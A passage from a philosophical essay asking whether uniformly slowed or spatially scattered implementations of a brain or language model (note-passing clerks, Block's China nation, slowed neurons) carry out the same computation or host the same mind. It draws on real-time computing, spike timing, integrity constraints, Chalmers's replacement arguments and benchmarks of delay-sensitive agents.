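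Weiskopf distinguishes two readings of van Gelder and Port. One is that time is continuous and a thinker enters a new cognitive state at practically every instant. He replies that many physical changes in a brain make no psychological difference. For example, chemicals drift slightly across the gaps between neurons in a fraction of a second, but the person may go on thinking the same thought. Van Gelder and Port argue that a tennis player needs states as finely graded as the flight of the ball. Weiskopf answers that she only needs to tell the ball's positions apart well enough to return it, and that nerves signal in all-or-nothing pulses. The dispute has little bearing on slow minds, because a continuous process stays continuous when it slows down.

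The other reading is that how long each step takes always matters to how well a thinker performs. Weiskopf agrees that timing matters to the organism, since a listener, for example, has to make sense of one sentence before too many others arrive. But he denies that psychologists must therefore use timing to identify someone's mental state. He describes Zenon Pylyshyn's view that only particular events of dividing 256 by 16 have durations, not the type of event. Even if every possible thinker took two seconds to do the division, that would be a fact about their hardware and not part of what it is to divide 256 by 16.

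Weiskopf adds that if the identity of a thought depended on the fine details of its timing, a child and an adult would rarely have the same thought, because nerve fibres in the front of the brain keep gaining insulation until adolescence, which speeds up some kinds of processing. He also notes that Decision Field Theory, a model of choice that dynamicists admire, has a free parameter for how long people take to compare one pair of expected consequences. The theory's designers set this parameter by fitting the model to data, much as the designers of a step-by-step model would.

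These replies work against the idea that a thought needs an exact duration, but they are less effective against a requirement that allows a range of speeds. Someone could hold that a child and an adult both understand speech because both keep up with it, and that a listener slowed a millionfold does not understand it. To assess that position, we need an account of tasks in which a late response counts as an error.

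### Computations with deadlines

Ritchie and Klein, in *Computing in the nick of time*, find such an account in real-time computing, where engineers distinguish three kinds of deadline. A system that misses a hard deadline has failed completely, as when an automatic landing system responds after the aircraft has hit the ground. With a firm deadline, an occasional miss is tolerable but the late result is worthless, such as a fragment of speech that arrives too late to be used in a video call. With a soft deadline, a late result loses value gradually, as when a web page loads slowly.

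If a computation takes c seconds at full speed and has to finish within d seconds, it can tolerate any slowdown factor up to d/c. A program that needs 2 milliseconds and has 10 can run five times slower and still finish on time. If it runs six times slower and the deadline is hard, it fails, even though every step is still correct. This threshold has an ordinary explanation, and it changes with the deadline.

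Ritchie and Klein's main example is the version of *Pac-Man* for the Atari 2600, a home games console. Pac-Man eats round dots in the arcade original but rectangles on the Atari. The console had no memory set aside for the picture, so its processor had to help draw each line of the screen while the television's electron beam was crossing it. The graphics chip was designed for backgrounds whose right half mirrors the left. Pac-Man eats the dots unevenly, so the two halves often differed, and the program had to supply the left half of the line and then replace it with the right half before the beam got past the middle. The beam crossed each line in 63.6 millionths of a second whether or not the program was ready, and rectangles were the best the programmers could manage in that time.

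Suppose the same program ran a thousand times more slowly on the same console, with an ordinary television. The instructions for one line would take 63.6 thousandths of a second, and in that time the beam would draw nearly four complete screens. The instructions would run in the same order as before, but there would be no game. Ritchie and Klein say that for a system of this kind correct timing is "constitutive of the computing task". The task includes having the right pattern ready when the beam arrives, as well as working out which dots remain.

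This challenges the second premise of the argument from steps, that states and rules make a computation the one it is. If a deadline is part of the computation, a slowed run that misses it has failed to carry out that computation. Ritchie and Klein connect this point with David Marr's view that a theory of an information-processing device should explain why it computes what it does. A cash register adds because shops need totals. An aircraft's landing system may add the same numbers to control a descent, and a sum that comes after touchdown doesn't serve that purpose.

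Ritchie and Klein distinguish timing from price and appearance, which engineers also care about but which are not part of a computation. An ugly, expensive adding machine still adds correctly, whereas a late instruction to the Atari's graphics chip is an error. They also distinguish correct timing from speed. Replacing the left half of the line too early would spoil the picture just as replacing it too late would, so an Atari with a faster processor might have to wait.

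Another objection is that the time at which a result is due can be made part of the answer. The task "compute A" becomes "compute A and T", where T is the moment at which A is due, and that is again a timeless problem. Ritchie and Klein reply that knowing when a result is due doesn't explain how a machine reliably produces it then. That is a good reply if the question is how to explain the machine's success, but it is weaker if the question is whether two runs have anything mental in common, because a defender of slow minds can say that minds depend on procedures, and the slowed Atari follows the same procedure even though it fails at the task.

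Some mental activities depend on timing more than others. A proof has no deadline, so a slowed mathematician carries out the same task as a fast one. Catching a ball has a strict deadline, and conversation has a looser one. A brain also has to meet deadlines inside its own body. People at rest breathe in every four or five seconds, and a brain slowed a thousandfold in an ordinary body would send the signal for the next breath more than an hour late. If the brain is entirely a real-time system, as Ritchie and Klein suggest it may be, few of its activities would remain the same activities when slowed.

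Ritchie and Klein describe real-time computing as sensitive to absolute time. But in the Atari's case, the television sets the absolute figure of 63.6 millionths of a second. If the television and the player were slowed by the same factor as the console, the program would meet every deadline again. Ritchie and Klein's argument therefore does not support an absolute minimum speed for minds. It makes Dennett's relative requirement part of the computation itself, whereas Dennett treated the twins as computing the same function and differing in what they could do with it.

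This view gives up medium independence. If the task includes feeding a television on time, a material must have enough distinguishable states and also change state at the right moments, which beer cans don't do. Ritchie and Klein accept this. They compare the program to an engine's valve lifter, which engineers can make in more than one way, though anything that does the job will share some structure with the usual part. Several different chips could run *Pac-Man* on a television, so the computation still isn't tied to one material, but it is now more like Piccinini's mousetrap than his Morse code. A computational functionalist who takes this view can explain why the beer cans have no mind in our world, but she can no longer say that only the abstract program matters.

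Pylyshyn assigned timing to the hardware and kept it out of psychology, while the dynamicists van Gelder and Port took the importance of timing as a reason to stop explaining the mind as computation. Ritchie and Klein think both sides assumed too narrow an idea of computing. Their view lets a psychologist treat the time limits on the brain's processing as facts about what it computes.

### Timing inside the brain

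Timing can matter between a computing system's own parts, as well as for meeting external deadlines. In such cases, the order of events may not be enough to tell what the system is doing. Klein (2018) argues this in *Polychronous Neural Assemblies and the Process View of Computation*, using a model of brain cells that signal one another with short electrical pulses, or spikes. In the model, a cell can belong to several groups, and its role at any moment depends on when it fires relative to the others. Klein concludes that we should think of computation as a process in time, and not just as a capacity to turn inputs into outputs.

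The model comes from *Polychronization* (Izhikevich, 2006). Its cells are connected by fibres of different lengths, so signals take different times to arrive. Suppose a signal takes 9 milliseconds to travel from cell A to cell C, and 1 millisecond from cell B to C. If A and B fire together, their signals reach C 8 milliseconds apart and C does not fire. If B fires 8 milliseconds after A, the signals arrive together and C fires. Suppose A and B also connect to cell D, with the two delays reversed. Then D fires when A fires 8 milliseconds after B. Whether C or D fires therefore depends on the order and timing of the spikes from A and B.

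Izhikevich ran such a network for five hours of simulated time, while a learning rule strengthened or weakened its connections according to the timing of the spikes. Groups of cells formed that fired at different times in fixed patterns, precise to a millisecond. A search found 1,973 groups, more than the number of cells, because each cell belonged to many groups. When he shuffled the connections between the excitatory cells, the same search found only 211, so chance accounts for a small part of the total.

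If the brain works like this, copying only the order of its spikes would lose information. C fires if B fires 8 milliseconds after A, but not if B fires 3 milliseconds after A, even though the order is the same. But a uniform slowdown also preserves the ratios between delays. If everything runs a thousand times slower, the signal from A takes 9 seconds, the signal from B takes 1 second, and B fires 8 seconds after A, so the two signals still reach C together. The slowdown preserves every group in the network, as long as the leak of charge inside each cell slows too. Preserving these ratios is enough for anything that depends on how the brain's own spikes line up with one another.

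Slowing a whole system equally preserves the relative timing of its parts, but changes their timing relative to events outside it. Smith (2018), in *Brain Tutorial ISCA2018*, describes a code in which the interval between the first spike and a later one represents a number. If the sender and receiver both slow down a thousandfold, the receiver still reads a 3 as 3, but if only the sender slows, the receiver reads it as 3,000. In the senses, the sender is often the outside world. *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* (2025) presents evidence that fine spike timing occurs across the senses and in very different kinds of animals.

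A brain that slowed down while the world did not would misjudge where sounds come from. A sound from the far right reaches the right ear about 0.6 milliseconds before the left. In a standard model of how animals locate sounds, the signal from the right ear takes a path to the "far right" cell that is 0.6 milliseconds longer, so the signals from both ears reach that cell at once. In a brain slowed a thousandfold, the longer path would add 0.6 seconds, but the sound would still reach the left ear only 0.6 milliseconds after the right, so the two signals would no longer reach the cell together. They would reach the cell with two equal paths almost together whatever the sound's direction, so every sound would seem to come from straight ahead.

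Spike timing is therefore a reason to amend the argument from steps, but not to abandon its conclusion. The second premise would have to say that a computation depends on its states, its rules and, in some systems, the proportions between its delays. A brain slowed evenly throughout would still perform the same computation, but a crowd of clerks posting notes at irregular intervals might not, even if they kept every note in order.

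However, the clerks could work at irregular speeds and still get the right cells to fire if they wrote the simulated time of each spike on its note and held the note until the calculation reached that time. Izhikevich's own network is a computer program that similarly tracks simulated milliseconds as numbers, so a slower computer would find the same groups after a longer wait. The clerks would be reproducing the brain's process, rather than merely calculating what it would do, only if a record of the delays can play the same role in a mind as real intervals.

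## The view that a scattered implementation is not the same system

A crowd of clerks passing notes differs from a brain in more than its timing, because the clerks are separate people in separate places. For example, a language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, needs roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. One person doing an operation every second without sleeping would need about 4,400 years, while a billion people sharing the work perfectly would need 140 seconds.

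In practice they couldn't share it perfectly, because each layer of a language model needs the results of the one before. If carrying notes from each layer to the next took a minute, a model with 80 layers would need about 80 minutes on top of the 140 seconds of arithmetic. In that time, a chip that produced 50 tokens a second would have produced nearly 250,000.

If the people round their numbers as the chip does and use the same random numbers to choose between likely tokens, they will write the same text, so the input-output function is the same. The algorithm is also the same, at least down to single multiplications, though a person multiplies from memory and a chip by switching transistors. Much of the causal organisation is the same too, since each result depends on the same earlier results. The material and location are different, and so is the history, because the parameters came from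 training on computers and the people copied them out. The crowd is also a separate object from the chip, so it could continue if the chip were destroyed.

Someone who denies that the crowd is "the same system" may mean that it is a different individual, just as two copies of a novel are different objects even though they are the same book. Nobody disputes this. But the person may instead mean that the crowd is a different kind of system, which many functionalists would dispute.

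Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, define several kinds of sameness exactly. For input-output sameness, let x be a system's present state, w any sequence of future inputs, and b(x, w) the output that the system would give after that sequence. Two states x and y play the same role if

b(x, w) = b(y, w) for every possible w.

The definition covers the order of the inputs but not the time between them, so a slow system can match a fast one. A giant lookup table can match it too, so Kanai and Ma think that matching inputs and outputs isn't enough for consciousness. They also require the inner parts to respond in the same way when someone interferes with them, and the states to be real distinctions in the system rather than labels chosen by an observer. The crowd plausibly meets these conditions. If someone alters a number on a clerk's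 note, the later results change as they would if someone altered the corresponding number in the chip's memory. The crowd clearly fails a stronger condition, which Kanai and Ma call duplication, because it also requires the same physical make-up.

### A nation acting as a brain

The best-known example of a scattered mind comes from *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), by the philosopher Ned Block. Block begins by imagining a body that looks like yours from the outside but has a group of little men in its hollow skull. The skull also contains lights for signals from the sense organs, buttons that work the muscles, and a card with a letter on it. The men follow a table of rules like a Turing machine's, and each man carries out one row. One man, for example, only waits until the card reads G and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together the men make the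 body behave as you would.

Block then gives the rows to the billion people of China, each of whom has a two-way radio linked to an artificial body. Satellites display the current letter to the whole country. For an hour, the nation does the work of your brain. Block thinks an hour is long enough for the nation to have your functional organisation. He argues that it could have it for just an instant, because a functional organisation includes what a system would do in other circumstances. If the nation ran a thousand times more slowly than you, its hour would cover only 3.6 seconds of your mental life, but by this reasoning it would still have the whole organisation.

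Machine functionalism identifies each mental state with a state in the table. If pain is one of these states, the nation is in pain whenever the satellites show the letter for that state. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be the nation, so he equally doubts that pain is a state of this kind. He calls this the Absent Qualia Argument. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience.

He considers the objection that the nation would be too slow to hold a conversation or play bridge, and replies that it's hard to see why its time scale should matter. We might meet intelligent beings who seem almost inanimate until we watch time-lapse films that show them talking to one another. They, in turn, could make sense of us only by watching us in slow motion. Treating time scale as all-important seems to him "crudely behavioristic". He adds that his argument requires only that a crowd working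 at normal speed be possible in principle.

Block doesn't object to distance between a mind's parts. He imagines clinics that remove people's brains for cleaning and keep them connected to their bodies by radio, and he sees nothing absurd in this. His doubts about the nation in his thought experiment, the most famous example of a scattered mind, come from how much its psychology and its equivalent of a nervous system differ from ours, not from its slowness or the distance between its parts.

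### Replies to the nation example

One reply is to deny that a mind can be made of other minds. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had stipulated that nothing that feels pain can consist of parts that could each feel pain on their own, to exclude swarms of bees. Block answers with another thought experiment, in which people smaller than electrons live in a distant region of space and fly spaceships that imitate our elementary particles. You settle there, eat the food and breathe the air, and after a few years your body consists mainly of these ships. Block thinks you would feel pain as much as ever, because your neurons work just as before.

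Another reply is that a brain is no more obviously capable of experience than a crowd. Block agrees that a "hunk of quivering gray stuff" isn't an intuitively plausible candidate either. But we know that we have both brains and experiences, which gives us a reason to set the doubt aside in our own case. The nation's winces are weaker evidence of pain, since somebody designed the nation to imitate us.

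A billion people are also far too few. In Block's version, each person has one row of the table, and the table needs rows for every state of the whole system. Philosophers often retell the story with one person for each neuron, which requires far fewer people. A system of 30 on-off units has about a billion states, and one of 300 units has more states than the observable universe has atoms. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports the Churchlands' estimate that the nation would need at least 10 to the power of 30 million members, which is about the number of states of a hundred million on-off units. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so intuitions about it deserve little trust. This reply weakens Block's evidence, but it gives no positive reason to think that the crowd feels anything.

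Block's own concession is more useful to functionalists. He distinguishes a functionalism based on common sense from one based on scientific psychology, which he calls Psychofunctionalism. If the nation matched you in every respect that scientific psychology describes, any psychological theory true of you would be true of it. He allows that this might be enough for it to share your beliefs and desires, but still doubts that it would share your qualia. One of his reasons is a thought experiment about identical twins, one of whom has worn colour-swapping lenses since birth. By the age of 21 the twins may function alike even though grass looks to one the way fire engines look to the other. On this view, a scattered copy of you could have the same thoughts as you without the same experiences.

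More recently, according to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block has argued that theorists neglect the possibility that consciousness needs the biological mechanisms beneath the brain's computations. If it does, a compact silicon chip would be no more conscious than the nation.

### Conditions on a system's parts

Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, tries to explain what a functionalist could object to in scattered implementations. He describes a functional organisation as a set of claims, for example that if part A is in state X, part B is in state Y and input C arrives, then A changes to state U. On the simplest account, a system has the organisation if it can be divided into parts and states in some way that makes every claim true. These claims don't include durations, so a uniformly slowed system satisfies them whenever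 the original does. However, some very strange systems satisfy them too. Shiller therefore proposes adding integrity constraints, which are conditions that a system's parts must meet before it counts as implementing the organisation.

Contiguity requires the material of each part to be connected. The nation violates this rule if a part corresponds to a group of people who live far apart, so a system can break the rule by being scattered but not by being slow. The rule applies only within each part, so if everyone who worked on one part sat at the same table, the tables could be on different continents. Shiller warns that brains might also break the rule, since nobody yet knows which groups of cells make up their functional parts.

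The independence constraint requires that the material making up one part of a system not depend on the states of the other parts. Shiller imagines a wall of frozen brains, one for every state that a brain can be in, and a computer that moves an arrow from brain to brain in the order that a living brain would go through those states. This violates the constraint because the arrow's position determines which tissue counts as the visual cortex. The violation would be no worse if the arrow moved only once a year or the brains were kept in different cities.

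Shiller worries about something similar in networks that send each layer's results to whichever processor is free. He calls it detachment, meaning that while the system is working, it is not yet settled which material will carry out the next stage. A crowd would have this problem if clerks passed their notes to anyone who was idle, however fast they worked, though working slowly would prolong the uncertainty. Giving each clerk a fixed job would avoid the problem.

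Separateness requires that the same material not determine the states of two parts. Shiller's Number Mapper fails this requirement because it stores a brain's entire state as one enormous number and looks up the next number in a table. Block's original nation also fails it, because a single letter on the satellites gives the state of the whole mind. A nation with one person per neuron meets it however slowly the people work, and spreading them out only makes their separateness more obvious.

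The naturalness constraint excludes parts and states that only a contrived description would pick out. Shiller's example is a grid of numbered mirrors facing another mirror, each showing deeper and deeper reflections of the whole grid. Since no pattern ever repeats, someone could pair the patterns with the successive states of a brain, even though the two have nothing else in common. The pairing would be equally contrived at any speed. Scattering could make a part less natural if the part consisted of strangers in hundreds of towns who shared only their role. Naturalness comes in degrees, which makes the constraint harder to defend if consciousness does not.

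Shiller also asks how easily one could read a system's organisation from its material. Contrast is high when one can tell the parts apart without tracing their behaviour, as with the parts of a car, and low for the employees of several firms who share an office. A snapshot of a slow system looks the same as one of a fast system, so slowness can't reduce contrast. Material complexity is greater when it takes a longer explanation to get from the material to the functional state. One can judge much of an army's state from its soldiers and equipment, but a corporation's debts depend on paperwork in many places. Order requires a systematic relation between physical forms and functional states, which encrypting a network's numbers would disrupt. Slowing a crowd of clerks would not change how well it does on any of these measures. The crowd could do well on all of them with labelled desks and plain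 numbers, but would do badly if its notes referred to files in other cities or if each region used its own code.

Causal integration requires the parts to bring about changes themselves. Neurons stimulate one another, but numbers in a computer's memory stay as they are until a processor changes them. Shiller imagines a publisher who prints a yearly atlas showing the state of each neuron in a brain. The editors work out each edition from the last. If each edition moved the brain forward by a thousandth of a second, one second of its life would take a thousand years. The ink does nothing to produce the next edition, and that would still be true if a new edition came out every millisecond, although the slowness makes it especially hard to think of the atlases as a mind. Whether a note-passing crowd meets the condition depends on whether its parts are the notes or the people.

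Continuity requires a part to keep the same material over time. To motivate this requirement, Shiller describes a machine that repeatedly takes apart a frozen brain and builds another from new atoms in the next state. He doubts that the series of brains would be conscious. Slowness can violate continuity indirectly. A neuron replaces its molecules gradually while it fires millions of times, but producing a single token in 4,400 years would take more than a hundred clerks in succession, each working for 40 years. A single clerk could produce the token if the clerk's aging slowed in proportion to the computation.

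Fragility concerns how small a disturbance can change a part's state. One wrong bit can wreck a program, while a brain tolerates stray firings. Slowing a system doesn't change the damage a misread digit does, but it allows more accidents during each step, and scattering the system exposes it to accidents in more places. Block mentions that a flood of the Yangtze could disrupt the nation in his thought experiment.

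Slowness by itself therefore violates none of these constraints, and scattering by itself directly violates only contiguity. A slow crowd with fixed jobs might even meet more of them than a fast computer, which moves data around its memory and uses shared processors to do the work. Shiller devised many of the constraints with ordinary computers in mind. He holds them tentatively, finds the case for each one from integrity alone somewhat weak, and has had trouble inventing examples that violate only one. Interviewing the crowd could not settle the matter, just as the testimony of Salom's android could not.

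### How many systems one computation makes

Even if a system carries out the right computation, it may be unclear how many minds it contains. The slicing problem is a thought experiment about a computer made of water pipes, in which a stream of water stands for 1 and no stream for 0. At one kind of junction, two jets collide and fall into an outlet only if both are flowing, so the output is 1 only when both inputs are. With enough junctions, the machine could do whatever an electronic computer does. Someone then presses a button, and a thin sheet slides through every pipe and junction, splitting each stream lengthwise. There are now two computers doing the same computation, and dye added to one never reaches the other. Pressing the button again merges them.

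Suppose the computation is enough for a conscious mind. If each running copy has its own mind, the sheet creates a second mind without adding any water, and further sheets would create more. If all copies of the same computation share one mind, the sheet makes no difference until a small disturbance makes the two sides diverge. A second mind must then begin, either at once, in which case a trivial change has created it, or gradually, in which case a fraction of a mind must be possible. A theorist who ties consciousness to a physical quantity, such as the energy of a field, can avoid this choice by saying that slicing divides the original consciousness between the two sides.

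Now suppose the water on one side flows half as fast. Both sides go through the same states, but at different times, so removing the sheet would no longer merge them smoothly. Anyone who counts one mind per computation has to say that a single mind is at two stages of its life at once. It seems more natural to count each run as a separate mind, as we count two performances when two orchestras play the same symphony at different tempos.

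Suppose a crowd of people carries out a system's computation, and managers assign two people to every job to catch mistakes. The two teams look like two systems if they never communicate, but like one system with spare parts if they compare every result. The number of people is the same either way, so the number of systems seems to depend on the links between the teams.

### Boundaries set by the speed of communication

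Suber recalls hearing Hofstadter suggest that the rate of communication separates one self from another. A neuron affects other neurons in the same brain very quickly, but can affect neurons in other people's brains only much more slowly, through speech and behaviour. Information passes in both cases, so perhaps only the rate makes two people different selves. Suber calls this a casual remark rather than a worked-out theory, but considers its consequences. Selves would expand as technology sped up communication between brains, and might come to include machines. They would also have a maximum size, because signals take longer to cross a larger system.

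Suppose a signal takes a thousandth of a second to pass between neurons in one brain, and a message takes one second to pass between two people. If everything slows a thousandfold, these delays become one second and about 17 minutes. Communication within each brain is still a thousand times faster than communication between the two people, so a standard based on relative speed leaves the boundary between the two selves where it was. A standard based on absolute speed would have the strange result that each slowed brain might break up into billions of selves, because its neurons would communicate no faster than two people do now.

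Slowing only some of the links may divide a system. If people in the same city could pass a note in one minute but letters between cities took a week, the links within each city would be about 10,000 times faster than the links between cities. By Hofstadter's standard, the nation might then contain one self for each city. A brain might divide in a similar way if only the fibres between its two halves slowed down.

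However, the effect of slow links also depends on whether the parts wait for each other. If every city stops work until the letters arrive, the nation goes through the same states as before, with long pauses between them. If the cities carry on without waiting, they use outdated information and their states soon differ from the original's. Cities that don't wait are much more plausibly separate systems, but the rate of communication is the same in both cases, so rate alone seems to be the wrong test of whether the parts form one system.

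Suber raises a different doubt. A neuron can signal particular cells in its own brain, but it can reach another brain only in a general way, because the cells that respond to a sentence vary by listener and occasion. Faster speech wouldn't change this. A better test might consider both how fast the parts communicate and how precisely one can affect another. Clerks could be precise however slowly they worked, since each note has an address, but that wouldn't settle whether they could act as a single agent.

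### Replacing a brain with slower parts

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers argues that functional organisation fully determines conscious experience. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same local job. The person's behaviour and reports never change. If the finished silicon brain had no experience, the person's experience must have vanished at one replacement or faded over many. A sudden disappearance would be an unexplained jump in nature. If it faded, a rational person would still sincerely describe vivid colours while seeing only faint ones. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the silicon brain would have the same experience as the original.

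The argument requires each chip to be as fast as the neuron it replaces. If a chip took a second to do what a neuron does in a millisecond, its signals would arrive too late to combine with the others. One slow chip among the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would probably go unnoticed, but a few billion would disrupt speech, movement and eventually breathing. The person's reports would change, so Chalmers's reasoning would no longer apply. As with a knob that slows only some of a brain's processes, this failure doesn't show what happens in a brain that is slow throughout.

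Chalmers's other thought experiment, dancing qualia, also fails with slow parts. It uses a switch that transfers control between a neural circuit and a silicon copy. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would change a person's experience without the person noticing, which Chalmers again finds implausible. A copy that ran a thousand times too slowly couldn't take over from the neural circuit, because after one second it would have completed only a millisecond of the circuit's normal activity.

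Philosophers may require functional duplicates to be in corresponding states at corresponding times. Taken literally, this requirement excludes even a uniformly slowed brain, so Chalmers's principle would imply nothing about whether such a brain has experiences. Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* notes that the principle also leaves open whether the laws of nature allow anything but nerve tissue to have the right organisation. In a forum discussion of the same title, a commenter adds that Block's nation isn't a causal copy of a brain, even if one ignores many biological details. The commenter thinks the nation's extra details might make a difference but doesn't consider them decisive.

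We can repair the argument by slowing the brain, along with the body and surroundings, before replacing any neurons. Slowing them by 1% about 700 times makes them a thousand times slower, and after each change the person does and says the same things in the same order. If experience had gone by the end, it must have vanished at one tiny change of speed or faded while the person noticed nothing. Chalmers rejects both outcomes for silicon. Next, we replace each slowed neuron with a person who has a radio and does the neuron's job at the same slow pace. Finally, we move these people apart. A radio signal can travel halfway around the Earth in less than a tenth of a second, well within the second that each neural step now takes.

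Each step in this series, from an ordinary brain to a scattered nation, preserves the organisation. Slowness can also help a scattered system, because slower parts can be further apart without their messages arriving late. Critics who think experience depends on living cells can still accept the slowing but reject the replacement, and those who think it depends on an absolute rate will object to the slowing.

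Gradual replacement also gives the nation a continuous history going back to the original person, which a nation organised from scratch would lack. But if the surgeons kept the old neurons and put them back together, there would be two candidates for being the original person, one with the continuous history and one with the original material. Chalmers's argument doesn't determine which candidate is the original person, because it concerns what kind of experience a system has, not whose experience it is.

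### Which kinds of sameness survive

Slowing a system where it stands preserves more than handing its work to a crowd does.

| Sense of "same" | The original chip, slowed evenly | A note-passing crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output function | Same, apart from timing | Same, if nobody makes a mistake |
| Algorithm | Same | Same down to single operations |
| Causal organisation | Same, including the ratios between delays | Disputed; depends on the crowd's arrangement and on which integrity constraints are right |
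| Task with a deadline | Different once the result is late | Different once the result is late |
| Material and location | Same | Different |
| Individual object | Same | Different |
| Kind of mind, if the original had one | Disputed by those who think speed matters | Disputed on several grounds |

With language models, it's less clear that the individual that matters is an object. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user's conversation partner is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than the abstract model or a piece of hardware. On that account, if a crowd took over from the chip halfway through a conversation and worked from the earlier messages, the user would still be talking to the same partner. A new conversation would have a different partner, even if the crowd used the same parameters. Slower replies wouldn't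 change the outcome in either case.

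## What delay costs in reasoning and planning

Most tests of language models pause the task while the model reasons. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure as a loop in which a program shows the agent the state of a task, waits for it to reason and choose an action, computes the next state and repeats. The loop doesn't track time, so the length of the wait can't affect the score.

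Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *System1-Arena*, gave 29 models 78,362 questions that stayed the same while the models worked. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate, with 81.1% correct and a typical response time of 2.3 seconds. Grok 4.7 took nearly three times as long and got 77.5%. Either model would have kept its score if each reply had taken a month. Some of the questions were forecasts, such as which of three energy prices would rise most over 90 days. A correct forecast that took four months would have earned full marks, but it would have been useless to a trader because the 90 days would already have passed.

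Slower answers are often better, but only because more reasoning goes into them. In the same study, Qwen3.8-27B got 70.2% right when it answered at once and 75.6% when it could first write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. Slowing a system adds waiting time without adding reasoning. A slowed agent can still take as many steps as it finds useful if the clock is paused, but if the clock keeps running, every step uses up time, and slowing the agent makes each step use more.

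### A simple model of the trade-off

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a description of any real system. An agent takes n steps of t seconds each and then acts. The quality of its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

1 − exp(−an),

where a measures how much each step helps. If a is 0.1, each step removes about 9.5% of the remaining error, so the early steps help most. Meanwhile the situation is changing, and the answer's worth decays at rate r. The value of acting after n steps is therefore

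V(n) = (1 − exp(−an)) × exp(−rnt).

Another step is worth taking while it adds more quality than the delay removes. The two balance when a × exp(−an) = rt × (1 − exp(−an)), which gives the best number of steps:

n = (1/a) × ln(1 + a/(rt)).

Let a be 0.1 and r be 0.01 per second. With one-second steps, the agent does best to take about 24 of them, for a value of 0.72. Changing the time per step gives these results:

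| Time per step | Value after 24 steps | Best number of steps | Value with that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.89 | 46 | 0.95 |
| 1 second | 0.72 | 24 | 0.72 |
| 10 seconds | 0.08 | 7 | 0.25 |
| 100 seconds | Almost 0 | 1 | 0.04 |

An agent slowed tenfold that keeps its old procedure gets a value of only 0.08, because its answer, though as good as before, arrives after four minutes instead of 24 seconds. Re-tuning the agent to stop after seven steps makes its answer much worse but triples the value. Re-tuning can't recover the whole loss, because the fast agent could take the same seven steps and finish sooner.

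The step time t and the decay rate r affect the value only through their product. Slowing the agent tenfold therefore has the same effect as making its answers decay ten times faster. Slowing the agent and the world by the same factor leaves the product, and so the value, unchanged. If r is zero, t has no effect, so 24 steps give a value of 0.91 at any speed, and further steps never lower it.

One can also read the decay as a deadline that might arrive at any moment without warning, where exp(−rnt) is the chance that it hasn't arrived by the time the agent acts. An agent that gets a warning can do better by keeping its best answer so far ready to give. With the same numbers, its average value would be about 0.90 at the original speed and 0.48 when slowed tenfold, compared with 0.72 and 0.25 for an agent that must choose when to act without knowing when the deadline will arrive. How much a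 slowdown reduces the agent's average value therefore depends on how the agent organises its thinking, as well as on how fast the world changes.

### The best program depends on the machine

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* develops a general theory of this trade-off. It begins with a weaker ideal, calculative rationality, which an agent meets if it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started thinking. A chess program that found the perfect move would meet this standard even if it took 10⁵⁰ times too long. Slowing a program doesn't change what it eventually returns, so Dennett's beer cans are as rational in this sense as their faster counterpart.

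They propose bounded optimality instead. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected value of running program l on machine M in a set of environments E. The bounded-optimal program is the l with the highest V among all programs that M can run. Because the definition depends on M, the best program for one machine may be a poor choice for a slower one.

In one example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is 8 seconds away, the best program runs the 7-second procedure. On a machine where everything takes 1.5 times as long, that procedure would finish after 10.5 seconds and its answer would be worth nothing, so the best program runs the 5-second procedure instead. When everything takes three times as long, only the 2-second procedure finishes in time, and beyond a slowdown of four times, none does.

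The theory also distinguishes computable functions from feasible ones. A function is computable if some program *eventually* gives the right output, and feasible on a given machine if some program gives it at the right moment. Slowing a machine does not change which functions are computable, but it shrinks the set of feasible ones. Someone who says that a slowed system keeps its capabilities and someone who says that it loses some may therefore both be right, if one means what the system can compute and the other means what it can feasibly do.

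When an agent doesn't know how long it has, the best program may be a series of procedures rather than a single one. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads postcodes on letters arriving at random intervals. The longer it spends on a letter, the more accurately it reads the code, but it has to deal with each letter before the next one comes. When letters arrived ten seconds apart on average, the best series of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network. A quick network gave a rough answer early, so the machine rejected fewer letters when the next one came soon, and slower networks improved the answer if there was time.

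They also describe a universal program for an agent that doesn't know its deadline in advance. It runs procedures suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 units and so on, one after another. If each procedure is the best for its own deadline and the program gets a signal when it must stop, then on a machine four times as fast it does at least as well as a program built for the actual deadline does on the original machine. A system that might run at many different speeds could therefore use one design at every speed and lose no more performance than a fourfold slowdown would cause.

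Bounded optimality complicates the comparison between a system and its slowed copy. The argument from steps compares two runs of one algorithm, but an agent that adapts to a lower speed may have to change its algorithm. The change preserves more of the agent's ability to act but makes it less clearly the same computation. A program that reads a clock to decide how long to think is an exception, because the fast and slow machines could both run it. However, the clock would give them different inputs, so they would stop after different numbers of steps.

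### Games that don't wait

Experiments with language models measure how much delay hurts performance. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six types of computer game. The games are Mario, Snake, Tetris, Temple (an obstacle course), River (steering and shooting) and Bird (flapping through gaps between pipes). The models get written descriptions of each game and choose among legal actions. A score of 100 means the player reached a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake.

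The experimenters ran the same games under a paused clock, a live clock, and live clocks running 1.5 times and twice as fast. Under a live clock, the last control stays in force while a model is deciding. They compared GPT-6.1-sol, a language model that reasons before it answers and took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, which picks from the options without writing any text and took about half a second. Averaging the scores over the six games gives these results:

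| Clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Live | 1.5 | 13.5 |
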